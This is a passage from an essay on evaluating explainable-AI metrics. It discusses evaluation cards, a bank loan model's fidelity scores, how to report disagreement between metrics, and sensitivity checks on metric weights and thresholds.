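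Much like Doshi-Velez and Kim, *Position* (2026) proposes keeping the formulas but validating each one, in this case for a particular task. This would address validity more directly than any of the other proposals, but it would take much more work, and somebody would still have to decide which task matters.

These alternatives still require judgment, but they make it easier to see and dispute. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly instead of embedding them in mathematics, where those affected have less chance to take part. A refused applicant can object to a bank that prefers a short explanation to a correct one, but would probably not recognise that preference in a weight of 0.7.

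### Evaluation Cards

Better reporting is an easier remedy. Gilpin and colleagues suggested a "nutrition label" that would list several scores for an explanation next to its intended purpose. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, May 2026) provides a more detailed template for researchers who introduce a new metric. Its review of eleven surveys found that researchers often don't report what property a metric targets, where its results apply, how stable it is, why it disagrees with other metrics or whether any code exists.

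The card has twelve fields. For fidelity, some of them might read as follows:

| Field | Possible entry for fidelity |
|---|---|
| Target property | how often the surrogate's outputs match the black box's |
| Evaluation context | 1,000 applicants to one bank, with the outputs "grant" and "refuse" |
| Assumptions | later applicants resemble these |
| Gaming risk | a surrogate can replace an embarrassing feature with a correlated one |
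| Known failure cases | features that nearly always occur together |
| Disagreement handling | for reasons for refusal, prefer tests that change one feature at a time |

A reader of this card would be much less likely to take S1's 96% as evidence of its reasons. But the template would still let a less careful author enter "faithfulness" as the target property. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card doesn't settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

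The card has a field for validation evidence but does not require any particular kind. In Gipiškis and Kurasova's own example, for the deletion score, this field notes that the score is very sensitive to the replacement value and takes a good deal of computing, neither of which shows that it measures faithfulness. A high score is also presented as good in the example, although the usual deletion score is the area under a curve, and a smaller area is better because removing the right features makes the model's confidence fall quickly. The template has no field for whether higher or lower is better.

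The card also cannot record the inputs, thresholds and weights that later researchers choose when they apply a metric, because it accompanies the paper that introduces the metric. Each of those researchers would need to report their choices separately.

### Reporting disagreement and sensitivity

When two scores favour different explanations, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did for the three-word film review, reporting both can show that the scores test different claims. In a card's field for disagreement, the author would explain which score matters for the intended use and why. This would also make it harder to publish only the flattering score.

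Agreement between scores is easier to mistake for independent support. S1 beats "grant everyone" on plain agreement, Cohen's kappa and balanced fidelity, but all three compare outputs for the same applicants, so they share the same limitations.

A sensitivity check repeats a calculation with other reasonable choices and reports how much the result changes. For a weighted total, it could report the range of weights over which the winner stays the same. In Margot and Luta's data on computers, SIRUS wins only when the weight on predictivity is below about 0.36, whereas in their data on students it wins with any weights. Readers who disagree about the right weights could see whether their disagreement changes the winner.

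For fidelity, the evaluator could vary how often postcodes and defaults occur together among the applicants, which changes S1's score but not S2's. This check gives evidence about reasons as well as robustness, but only if the evaluator varies the right thing. Fresh samples of 1,000 similar applicants would typically move S1's score by only about 0.6 percentage points, which would look reassuring.

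Even with a complete card and thorough checks, the bank would still have to decide what score is high enough. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with clear thresholds for a good explanation. Whether 96% is enough depends on how the bank wants to use S1. It may be enough for a rough forecast of how many loans the model will refuse, but no score of this kind would justify telling an applicant that a past default was the reason for a refusal.
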